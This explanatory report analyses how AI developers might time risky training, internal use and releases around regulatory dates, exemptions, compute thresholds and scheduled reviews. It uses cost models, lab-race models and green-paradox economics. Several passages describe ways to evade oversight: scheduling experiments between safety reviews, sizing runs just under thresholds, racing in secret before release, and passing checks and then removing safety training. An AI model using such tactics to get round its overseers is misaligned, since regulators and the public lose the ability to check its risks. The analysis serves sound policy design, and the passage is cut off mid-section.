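# How AI developers may time risky training and releases around regulatory dates, exemptions and reviews

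## Regulatory dates and the AI activities they govern

Laws on artificial intelligence usually take effect on dates that developers know in advance. Many exempt existing systems or apply only above a certain size, and some expire or come up for review on a fixed day. A company may therefore gain by timing or sizing hazardous work so that it faces fewer requirements. For example, it might release a model in December because the same model would need months of outside testing in January. A rule meant to make AI safer could thus temporarily bring dangerous work forward, or let some of it avoid the safeguard altogether.

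Researchers have measured this kind of behaviour in other industries. For AI developers, the evidence is mostly models, warnings and some suggestive dates, with very little direct observation.

### The life of a rule

A hypothetical government announces in March 2030 that developers must let independent testers examine any very large AI model before its public release. Parliament debates the text and adopts it in December 2030. Developers must comply from 1 January 2032, the rule's *application date*. The 22 months between the announcement and the application date are the rule's *lead time*. The regulator cannot fine anyone until January 2033. In January 2034 a committee must examine whether the rule still works, and in January 2037 the rule ends unless parliament renews it.

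According to the chronology in European Sources Online, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, in December 2023, about twenty months before its first duties on general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) took effect. The power to fine developers followed a year after the duties. The European Commission said in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the duties still bound developers during that year, but a firm that only wanted to avoid fines would plan around the later date.

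A developer who rearranges a year's work around a regulatory date risks the date or the rules changing. According to the law firm Skadden, late guidance led to speculation that the EU would delay its general-purpose duties, but they took effect on time. A year later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did postpone duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for credit scoring or critical infrastructure, less than four weeks before they would have applied. New York's governor signed a law on the most advanced models in December 2025 and signed amendments to it three months later, with an application date of January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

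Several provisions decide who gains from being on which side of the line. An *exemption for existing systems*, or grandfathering, frees whatever was on the market or in use before the application date from some or all duties. The EU treats high-risk systems this way: once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, the European Union lets it go on selling identical units on the old terms for as long as the design stays the same. A *grace period* is weaker, since existing systems get extra time and must then comply too. Generative systems already on the EU market when a duty to mark AI output began got four months. (Confusingly, the EU text also uses "grace period" for the high-risk arrangement, which outside the public sector has no end date.)

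A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. It can apply to something quite minor, such as the EU's 18-month permission for certain existing inspection bodies to assess high-risk AI systems. A *scheduled review* is a re-examination of a rule, a model or a firm's safety measures on a date or at an interval fixed in advance. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, a state department must assess every year whether the law's definitions still fit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Large developers must also review their own safety frameworks at least yearly (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

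A *threshold* is a level of training compute, revenue or capability above which duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer.

### What a developer can move

A developer brings a model to the public through a series of steps and has some freedom over the date of each. The last step in the table concerns the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

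| Activity | How its date can move | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Order early, or stockpile | Nearly everything; the firm can resell the chips or give them other work |
| Training run | Start sooner, or use more chips for less time | The firm can stop and delete the model, but cannot retrieve a stolen copy |
| Internal use | Begin during training, or go on for months before any release | The firm can end the use; code the model wrote and successors it helped build remain |
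| Limited release | Admit a few chosen customers first | The firm can cut off access |
| Public release through a website or programming interface | Launch early with fewer tests, or hold back a finished model | The firm can withdraw the model, but past misuse stands |
| Publication of weights | Upload at any time once the model exists | Almost nothing; strangers keep their copies |

The gaps between these steps can be long. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it to the public. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have been available to staff first. Whether GPT-4 existed before a given date could therefore depend on whether one counts from internal availability or public release.

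The *trigger*, the event that brings a duty into play, determines which step a developer has reason to rush. In the imagined country the trigger is public release. A developer there can train an enormous model and use it in-house for a year without any tester seeing it, so only the launch is worth rushing. If the trigger were the start of training, developers would have reason to rush the training run instead, and a firm might begin one on 31 December 2031 with its security half finished. The worst design exempts every model whose weights are public by the application date, because it rewards developers for rushing the one step that nobody can reverse. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the EU market, but this works well enough only when the model is on the developer's own servers, and hardly at all once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

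Existing laws tie developers' duties to a mix of events. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Most EU duties on general-purpose models begin when a developer places the model on the EU market. However, the duty to notify the European Commission can apply earlier, because it falls due within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which it may know before training starts.

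Pistillo calls the AI Act's coverage of internal use an open question. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues interpret the phrase "putting into service", which appears in the Act beside "placing on the market", as a reference to internal use. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, count a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. California requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of internal use, but a late change to the bill, listed in the California Legislature's analysis, removed assessments of those risks from public view. The state receives confidential summaries. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell when a developer began using a model internally.

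Several papers argue that regulatory duties should begin earlier, for reasons that have little to do with how developers time their work around deadlines. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that duties should begin by the start of training, because a model could be stolen from then on. It also warns against relying only on checks during development, since a firm could pass them, remove the model's safety training and deploy the more dangerous version. *AI Model Registries* (2024) compares AI with drugs, which American developers register before clinical trials, and with pesticides, which they register before manufacture. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate approvals for training, for the release of weights and for access through an interface. Separate approvals would also reduce the incentive to rush, since a developer that completed one step before a deadline would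 still need approval for any steps that came after it.

### Four timing responses

*Front-loading* means doing something earlier than planned because a rule is coming. For example, if a rule applies from 1 January 2032, a developer might release a model in December 2031 instead of the following spring. If many firms did this, releases covered by the rule would rise before 1 January and fall afterwards, while other releases would continue at their usual rate. *Bunching* is an unusual concentration of activity on the favourable side of a date or threshold. A postponement provides a stronger test of whether the date affects timing, because if parliament delays the rule by a year and the December launches move back to spring, the date was the reason for the earlier launches.

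Developers can also wait for a rule to end if it has a sunset clause or is a temporary ban. A firm under a two-year halt on the largest training runs can spend the time buying chips and preparing data, then start training the day after the halt lapses. The signs would be a lull in large runs before expiry, a burst of them afterward, and earlier spending that makes little sense unless the firm expected the halt to lapse.

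A developer can also stay under a threshold, for example by planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it would have preferred 12 × 10^24. This is a matter of timing if the developer holds back only until the threshold rises or its lawyers are ready. A cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it would be good evidence that developers are deliberately staying under it, provided that neither existed before anyone proposed the threshold. A single model just below it might only reflect the developer's budget.

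The last response is to schedule work between reviews. If a committee examines a firm's safety measures every January, the firm could begin an experiment the committee would dislike in February and have most of a year to finish it. Detecting this would require comparing the review calendar with dated internal records of training and use, because published release dates would not show it.

### Why a date does not reveal a motive

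If a developer releases a model every two months, there is an even chance that one of its releases falls in the month before a randomly chosen deadline. With four such developers on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one of them releases in that month is 94 per cent. A launch just before a deadline is therefore likely even if no developer knew about the rule.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners, shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine. The usual concern is that firms will rush releases, but here a firm held one back. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq calls the timing significant and describes the restriction as the sort of staged access that EU guidance recommends. Anthropic's stated reason was to limit misuse, especially by cybercriminals, and to give defenders time to adapt. The commentary adds that developers used to restrict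 models mostly for commercial reasons, offering the best one as a premium product. All of these motives are consistent with the launch date, so the timing alone doesn't show which of them explains the restriction.

Better evidence would be a memo that moves a launch and gives the reason, or a testing period much shorter than the same firm allowed for its previous models. Public evidence is sparse. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the AI Act up to a month after fines became possible. They found a little over 1,500 among more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes. Some developers declared that the Act did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose. But a laboratory that had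 moved a launch to avoid a duty would have no reason to say so on Hugging Face, so the scarcity of mentions is weak evidence in either direction.

### Moving risk and adding risk

Timing can do harm by shifting events to another date or by adding events that would not otherwise have happened, and an Australian family policy shows the difference. In May 2004 the government announced that it would pay $3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. Brunner and Kuhn (2014) report an estimate by Gans and Leigh that over 1,000 births, 6 per cent of those expected in the 28 days before the start, were moved to July or later, mostly through the scheduling of inductions and caesareans. Those children would have been born anyway, but according to the e61 Institute's *Baby Bonus led to more children, not just earlier births* (2025), the payment also led to about 16,250 extra births in its first year,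 and by 2022 mothers reached by the policy had gone on to have 6.8 per cent more children. Comparing the number of births on either side of 1 July would have revealed the shift but not the extra births.

An AI developer that launches the same model three months early, with the same tests, brings roughly the same amount of risk forward. This still does harm because everyone else has three months less to prepare. (Climate economists worry about a related effect, the green paradox, in which announcing stricter future policy increases fossil fuel extraction now.) The developer adds risk if it skips tests to make the date, or if launching early gets it a permanent exemption.

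The second route can matter more than the early date. The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In an invented example, a model's hazard is 0.2 per cent without the safeguard that the imagined rule requires and 0.1 per cent with it. If the developer launches the model in January 2032 with the safeguard and retires it in January 2034, the total risk is about 2.4 per cent. If the developer launches in October 2031 and adds the safeguard in January, the total is about 3 per cent. If the October launch also earns a permanent exemption, the model runs for all 27 months at the higher hazard, and the total is about 5.4 per cent. Of the three percentage points this adds to the risk of the January launch, 0.6 come from the early start and 2.4 from the lost safeguard.

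The example assumes a *state hazard*, meaning a danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of capability. Launching early then adds risk even if the tests are identical, unless the model is also retired early. Some dangers may instead be *step hazards*, which come with each advance to a higher level, as when a new model first runs and nobody yet knows what it can do. For these, moving the date by three months changes the total risk only if hurrying makes the step more dangerous or waiting would have made it safer.

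## How a coming rule changes the best release date, for one firm and for rivals

Suppose a developer in the imagined country plans to release a model in March 2032, about two months after the testing rule starts to apply. The rule exempts models on the market by 1 January from some of its duties. The developer can release in March and pay for full compliance, or rush to release in late December. A short calculation shows how many months the developer could bring the release forward before rushing outweighs the benefit of the exemption. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any AI developer's accounts.

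### The cutoff for a single developer

Suppose a release is due n months after the application date. Launching it just before the application date instead costs the developer (c/2)n², where c sets how quickly the cost rises as the launch moves earlier. The cost grows with the square of n because the due date was already the developer's best choice. At that date, the gain from selling slightly earlier balances the loss from a slightly less finished product, so moving the launch by a few days costs almost nothing. Each further month costs more than the one before. If c is $2 million, the first month costs $1 million and the fourth costs $7 million.

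What the developer saves depends on K, the cost of compliance over the model's lifetime. It also depends on p, the chance that the rule starts on time, and on g, the share of K that the exemption removes. The expected saving is p·g·K, so hurrying pays as long as

(c/2)n² < p·g·K

Solving for n gives the longest move worth making:

n* = √(2pgK/c)

If K = $40 million, p = 0.8, g = 0.5 and c = $2 million, the expected saving is $16 million and the cutoff is four months. Bringing a release forward to December costs $1 million if it was due at the start of February and $9 million if it was due at the start of April, so the developer moves both. For a release due at the start of May, the cost is $16 million and the developer is indifferent, while a release due in June keeps its date.

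Moving a launch from April to February saves nothing, because both months fall after the rule takes effect. Developers therefore move their releases to the last days of December. If the industry has five releases due each month, twenty move to that period, leaving none from January through April. Together, the developers spend about $107 million to release early and expect to save $320 million.

Five releases a month is somewhat more than the industry's pace in early 2025, at least for the largest models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, which counted six new models above 10^25 FLOP in two months. At that rate of three a month, twelve releases would move instead of twenty.

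### What the numbers mean for AI

Estimates of K vary widely. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the strictest version of the EU rules then under discussion at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model, or roughly €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. A low figure helped The Future Society's case for stricter rules, but its estimate did include five extra full-time staff and a repeat of the outside tests after a failure. If K is $1.5 million and the other numbers stay the same, the cutoff falls to a little over three weeks and only about four releases move.

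*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, or adds up to 17 per cent to development costs. The two figures match only for a project costing about €2.4 million, so the percentage probably does not apply to a frontier model. The Future Society estimates that a 10^25 FLOP model costs €234 million to build. If the 17 per cent did apply, compliance would add about €40 million to that.

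Waiting may cost more than paperwork. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. If a law required a 30-day wait, a developer whose model would be obsolete within a year or so would lose a month of sales for good. For a model earning $40 million a month, that loss alone would equal K in the example. The cost would be much smaller if the government could test the model while the developer was still finishing it.

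The value of g depends on the law and on how long a model stays in use. In the EU, general-purpose models already on the market when their duties began in August 2025 got a two-year grace period (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Suppose a model stays on sale for four years and its compliance costs fall evenly over that time. The grace period then removes half the cost, so g is 0.5. If the developer retires the model within two years, the grace period is equivalent to a permanent exemption, so g is 1 and the cutoff in the example rises from 4 months to 5.7. If existing models get no relief, g and the cutoff are both zero, and in this calculation an announced date gives the developer no reason to hurry.

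The cost of hurry, c, covers overtime, extra chips, missing features and any damage to the developer's reputation. It depends on the lead time. A developer that learns of a rule one month ahead can hardly do five months' work in that month, whereas 22 months' notice lets it rearrange its whole schedule fairly cheaply. The cost also varies between developers. If one can drop tests without customers noticing, its c might be $0.5 million, and its cutoff would then be eight months. The developers that can cut corners most cheaply therefore hurry the most to get the exemption.

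### What hurry leaves untested

The term (c/2)n² includes only the developer's own costs. If the developer saves time by testing less, other people bear part of the cost.

Before a release, developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If each round takes two weeks, a three-month schedule allows about six rounds. Cutting the schedule to one month leaves two, and the second may reveal a fault that nobody has time to fix.

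A short testing schedule is most likely to miss the problems that take longest to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes a fixed minimum testing period, argues that more capable models show problems that are harder to bring out quickly, for example in long tasks, in the use of memory or among many copies working together. Anthropic made a related point about single-question tests in November 2026. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that a model may refuse a harmful request at first but give way after the user gradually changes the context.

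It is still very uncertain how much danger a developer adds by skipping a month of testing, because the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test setting. If a third month of testing would have found nothing, dropping it does no harm. A developer might instead keep that month and save time by launching with fewer features or in fewer languages.

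In the example, the twenty releases arrive an average of two months early, for a total of 40 months of lost preparation, and the developers' net gain is about $213 million. If all 40 months came out of testing, the harm to outsiders would exceed that gain if each lost month caused more than about $5.3 million in expected damage. This calculation excludes any harm from the safeguards that the exempt models lack after launch.

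### Doubt about whether the date will hold

If p falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the cutoff in the example falls from four months to two, and ten releases move forward instead of twenty. The number of releases that move only halves when the chance falls to a quarter, because the shortest moves cost so little that even a small expected saving covers them. The total time moved does fall to a quarter, from 40 months to 10, because the releases that stop moving are the ones that would have moved furthest.

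A postponement has the same effect on the developer as a cancellation. Suppose the developer hurries its March release into December 2031, and parliament then moves the date to January 2033. The model would have been exempt anyway, so the developer gained nothing by hurrying, and any tests it dropped remain undone. Developers with releases due in early 2033 now face the same choice about whether to hurry, perhaps with more doubt about the new date.

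AI developers have had good reason to doubt that rules will start on schedule. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that 46 chief executives signed a letter on 3 July 2025, a month before the EU's general-purpose duties were due, as part of a campaign to "stop the clock". Those duties started on time, but a year later the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems. In both summers, a sensible developer would have put p between zero and one but had trouble choosing a value.

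A developer that fears only fines has even less reason to hurry. It could ignore the EU's duties for general-purpose AI during their first year and avoid that year's compliance costs without changing its launch date.

The measured evidence comes from trade. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States decided every year whether to renew China's normal tariff treatment, and a refusal would have raised tariffs. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that imports rose significantly ahead of the decision and fell after the renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62 per cent as large as the possible tariff change, even though the implied chance of a refusal averaged only about 3.2 per cent a year.

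VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* explains how the researchers got the 3.2 per cent. They knew when the tariff might rise and by how much, and used the stockpiling to estimate how likely importers thought the rise was. The researchers observed the rush directly, but the percentage depends on their model of how firms hold stock. In that model, stockpiling is directly proportional to the probability, much as the total time moved is in the cutoff calculation. With p at 0.032, the example still has a cutoff of 0.8 months, and four releases move.

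The pattern was also strongest for imported goods that store well, according to the paper's earlier version by Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019). An AI release may resemble a storable good if its exemption lasts for years, though finishing a model early is much harder than buying parts early. These studies include no comparable measurement for AI releases.

### Rivals, a prize and a shared danger

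A developer with competitors has another reason to be early, since it can lose customers by being late. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled this kind of race well before the current laws. It compares developers that follow safety procedures with developers that skip them, move faster and risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race where skipping the procedures makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps only if the chance of a setback is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range developers choose safety without regulation, and below it the group as a whole is better off if they skip the procedures.

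*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Its safety effort is fixed. A lab that spends a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner.

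The labs compete for commercial leadership, a prize Gan assumes is worth half of the industry's total value at the end (π = 0.5). Arriving first helps a lab but does not guarantee it the prize, because customers can switch later. Each month ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the *contest sensitivity*, which Gan sets at 0.075 a month. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A lab one month ahead of the other two has a chance of about 35 per cent, and a lab one year ahead has a chance of 55 per cent.

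The danger, by contrast, is shared, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Slower research makes a catastrophe less likely in the baseline because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each advance. Gan defines the *value of a month*, V, as how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period.

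Now consider one lab deciding whether to arrive a month later. It causes only its own part of the danger, so with N labs its delay cuts the cumulative hazard by V/N. In exchange, it receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r. Its rivals also gain on it, which costs it κ(N−1)π/N of its expected payoff. The delay is worthwhile for the lab only if V/N is at least as large as r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives

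V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs and r at 0.25 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The racing lab refuses any delay that would lower the cumulative hazard by less than this.

A common rule that sets one research share for all three labs changes both sides of the decision. It counts the reduction in danger at every lab. It also takes the prize out of the matter, because some lab will win it whether they all arrive in May or in June. Only discounting is left, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25 per cent a month. Gan obtains these results:

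| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choosing separately, with a prize that ignores speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

(The 12-month limit is a "deadline" in the sense used by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper: it caps how long development may be held up. It has nothing to do with the date on which a law applies.)

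Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one lab adopts the rule's slow pace alone, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the improvement under the common rule.

Safety requirements that don't limit speed don't slow the race either. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits. If such audits raised every lab's safety effort from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent.

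None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered them as illustrations and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3 per cent hurdle follows from that choice, so it is not evidence that labs race this hard.

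The gap is smaller with other inputs. If full speed carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Below a probability of roughly 12 per cent, or with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed racing share an equilibrium. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, so labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. The main result, that separate labs go faster than a common rule would have them go, is more robust than any of the numbers.

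### A date for everyone and an exemption for one

Gan's model does not include a date on which a rule starts to apply. The rest of this subsection is an inference from the model's contest formula, in which the odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates.

If a rule leads all three labs to arrive three months earlier, each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize, but the risk of catastrophe rises. Near the racing pace, each month earlier that all three arrive adds about 0.08 to the cumulative hazard. One such month would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 per cent.

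Now suppose only one of three labs qualifies for the exemption before the date, and its two rivals must each spend three extra months on outside testing. With κ at 0.075, the exempt lab's chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to about 38.5 per cent, and each rival's falls to just under 31. The exemption is then worth more to that lab than the compliance cost it saves, partly because its rivals don't have it.

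Competition can also lead developers to bring forward releases that fall beyond the cutoff for a developer with no rivals. Suppose three rivals each have a release due five months after the rule's date. As in the earlier example, hurrying costs each of them $25 million and saves an expected $16 million, so a developer with no rivals would keep its date. Suppose the three also compete for a $200 million prize, using Gan's κ only for a sense of scale. A developer five months ahead of both rivals has a 42 per cent chance of winning, and one five months behind both has a 26 per cent chance. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with all three keeping their dates.

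| | Both rivals keep their dates | Both rivals hurry |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps its date | 0 | −15.5 |
| The developer hurries | +8.6 | −9 |

Hurrying is the better choice in both columns, and also when only one of the rivals hurries, so all three developers hurry. Each ends up $9 million worse off than if nobody had moved, with the same one-in-three chance as before. The exemption's expected saving was $16 million for each developer, and they hurried partly out of fear of their rivals, but a regulator who saw three launches in December might conclude that the exemption was worth at least $25 million to each.

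The result depends on the size of the prize. Below about $100 million, a five-month lead would not cover the $9 million shortfall, and three developers who all started from their planned dates would have no reason to change them. The result also depends on whether launching a single model early gives a lasting lead, which κ was not designed to measure.

### When the threat of a race supports restraint

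In Gan's model, labs choose their pace once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate below the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and its own capability has the larger effect.

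Racing here means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at the same speed as the safety threshold. Which of the two can last depends on the *effective hazard*, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward.

In one example from the paper, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race, so permanent pacing is unstable. Above 1, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so constant racing is unstable. Between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

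In the middle range, firms can keep racing even when both would gain from pacing. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both would be better off pacing from a tie at the threshold. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, so the race continues.

The same fear can hold firms back. Fudenberg and Koh consider a strategy in which both firms pace until one breaks away, then both race forever. The threat to race is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then a firm's best reply to a rival that races. The threat keeps both firms pacing if and only if each does at least as well when both pace as when both race. More danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. A very low hazard makes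 it impossible. So does a late start, at least in the equilibrium that the paper studies most closely. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

This helps explain why the two papers differ on voluntary promises. In Gan's model, a pledge to go slowly collapses because every lab gains by breaking it and the others can't respond. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond if they notice that a rival has sped up. But a firm that hides its newest capabilities until release can build a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. If safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development and the delay is six months, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-4, a firm that raced in secret throughout the delay would be three months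 of full-speed work ahead of a rival that kept its pledge. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms could shorten the delay.

Their main model has no application date either, but it seems to imply that the threat of retaliation restrains firms least just before a law limiting their speed takes effect. For example, two firms might each hold back for fear of a race, knowing that a law will limit both firms' speed from 1 January. If one sped up in December, its rival could retaliate for only a few weeks before the law stopped it from racing, and the first firm might keep its lead afterwards. An exemption for whatever exists by 1 January would make speeding up even more tempting. If the law limited only public releases, the rival could go on retaliating through internal development, so the threat would weaken less.

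## Exhaustible resources and the green paradox

In the examples so far, a developer hurries to earn an exemption or to keep up with a rival. The owner of an oil field may hurry even if a coming rule exempts nothing. The field holds a fixed amount of oil, and if climate policy will make that oil less valuable in ten years, the owner may prefer to sell it this year. Economists call this the green paradox, and they have worked out the theory in detail and tested parts of it on coal and oil markets.

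### When to sell a barrel

Suppose an owner can sell a barrel of oil today for $60, extraction costs nothing and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year. If the owner sells and invests the money, it will have $63 in a year. It should therefore sell today if it expects a price of $61 next year, but leave the barrel in the ground if it expects $66.

Other owners make the same comparison, and their decisions move the price. If they all expect $66, they hold oil back. That raises today's price and leaves more oil for next year, which lowers next year's price. They stop adjusting when selling now and selling later pay equally well, which happens when the price rises at the rate of interest. This is *Hotelling's rule*, which the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats it as one case of the rule that one should wait as long as the reward grows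 faster than the discount rate. The same rule covers when animals should mature and when people should retire.

If extraction has a cost, only the profit can earn interest. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn uses this version of the rule in *Public policies against global warming* (2008):

annual rise in price = interest rate × (price − extraction cost)

At a price of $60 and a cost of $10, the owner would have $50 to invest, so an expected rise of $2.50 is enough to make waiting as good as selling.

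A small example shows how a whole market divides its oil over time. Many competing owners hold 100 units between them and can sell in two periods. If they sell q units in a period, the price in that period is 100 − q. Extraction costs nothing, and the interest rate is 25 per cent per period, roughly what 4.6 per cent a year comes to over five years. Owners sell everything eventually, because any price above zero is better than leaving oil in the ground. Hotelling's rule requires the second price to be 1.25 times the first:

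100 − q₂ = 1.25 × (100 − q₁), where q₁ + q₂ = 100

The solution is 55.6 units in the first period and 44.4 in the second. The price rises by 25 per cent, from 44.4 to 55.6.

### An announced expropriation

Now the government announces a tax of 20 per unit that will apply only in the second period. If owners kept to their old plan, a unit sold in the second period would bring them 55.6 − 20 = 35.6. A unit sold in the first period would bring 44.4, which grows to 55.6 with interest. Owners therefore sell more in the first period, and their sales push down the first price until

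80 − q₂ = 1.25 × (100 − q₁)

Extraction is now 64.4 units in the first period and 35.6 in the second. The total is still 100, but buyers burn 16 per cent more in the first period than they would have without the tax.

*The Green Paradox* (Sinn 2012), a shorter article for general readers, compares such policies to an announced expropriation. An owner who fears losing its oil field in a revolution will pump faster while it still can. In the example, the tax takes 31 per cent of the second-period price. If there were no tax but a 31 per cent chance that a new regime would seize the field, owners who care about their average return would bring forward the same 8.9 units.

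What matters for the speed of extraction is how the tax changes over time, as a few variations on the example show.

| Tax in first period | Tax in second period | First extraction | Second extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 64.4 | 35.6 |
| 16 | 20 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

A tax that rises from 16 to 20 grows at the rate of interest. It costs the owner the same in today's money whenever the owner sells, so it gives the owner no reason to sell earlier or later. A tax that grows faster than the rate of interest speeds up extraction, and one that grows more slowly delays it.

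If the government sets the tax as a percentage of the price, it has less room to raise it without speeding up extraction. Sinn shows that the percentage can grow no faster than the interest rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. He puts the average cost of producing crude oil in 2006 at about 15 per cent of the price. With interest at 5 per cent, a 20 per cent tax could then rise to only 20.15 per cent after a year.

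Sinn applies the same reasoning to home insulation, solar subsidies and efficient cars. All of them reduce demand for oil, and owners who expect the reduction to grow quickly have reason to sell early. In the 2012 article, he proposes a worldwide cap on emissions, introduced too fast for owners to respond. He also suggests that green "saber-rattling" may help explain why fossil fuel prices fell in real terms between 1980 and about 2000. This is conjecture, since many other things also affected prices then.

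Announcing a tax can affect extraction even if the tax never takes effect. If owners think there is an even chance of the tax of 20, they extract 60 units in the first period. That brings forward 4.4 units, half as many as if they were certain of the tax. If legislators then drop the tax, the owners have still extracted those units early.

### Lead time and the mix of fuels

The tax slows extraction slightly when there is no lead time, as in the last row of the table, but speeds it up when owners get a whole period's notice.

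With several fuels, the lead time can also change which one people burn. Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2008), in *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity*, modelled a cap on carbon dioxide emissions in an economy with several exhaustible fuels. If the cap has a lead time, emissions rise as soon as the government announces it, partly because people will burn less fuel while the cap binds, which leaves more to burn beforehand.

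A cap also makes low-carbon fuels more valuable. By Sinn's figures, coal releases about 2.4 times as much carbon dioxide as methane for the same energy, so gas provides much more energy per ton of emissions permitted under a cap. Gas owners therefore have reason to save their gas until the cap takes effect, and the economy relies more on coal in the meantime. Emissions can rise before the cap even if total energy use barely changes.

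### More emissions now or more damage in total

Gerlagh (2010), in *Too Much Oil*, distinguishes a *weak* green paradox, in which emissions rise now, from a *strong* one, in which the total damage from emissions, discounted to present value, also rises.

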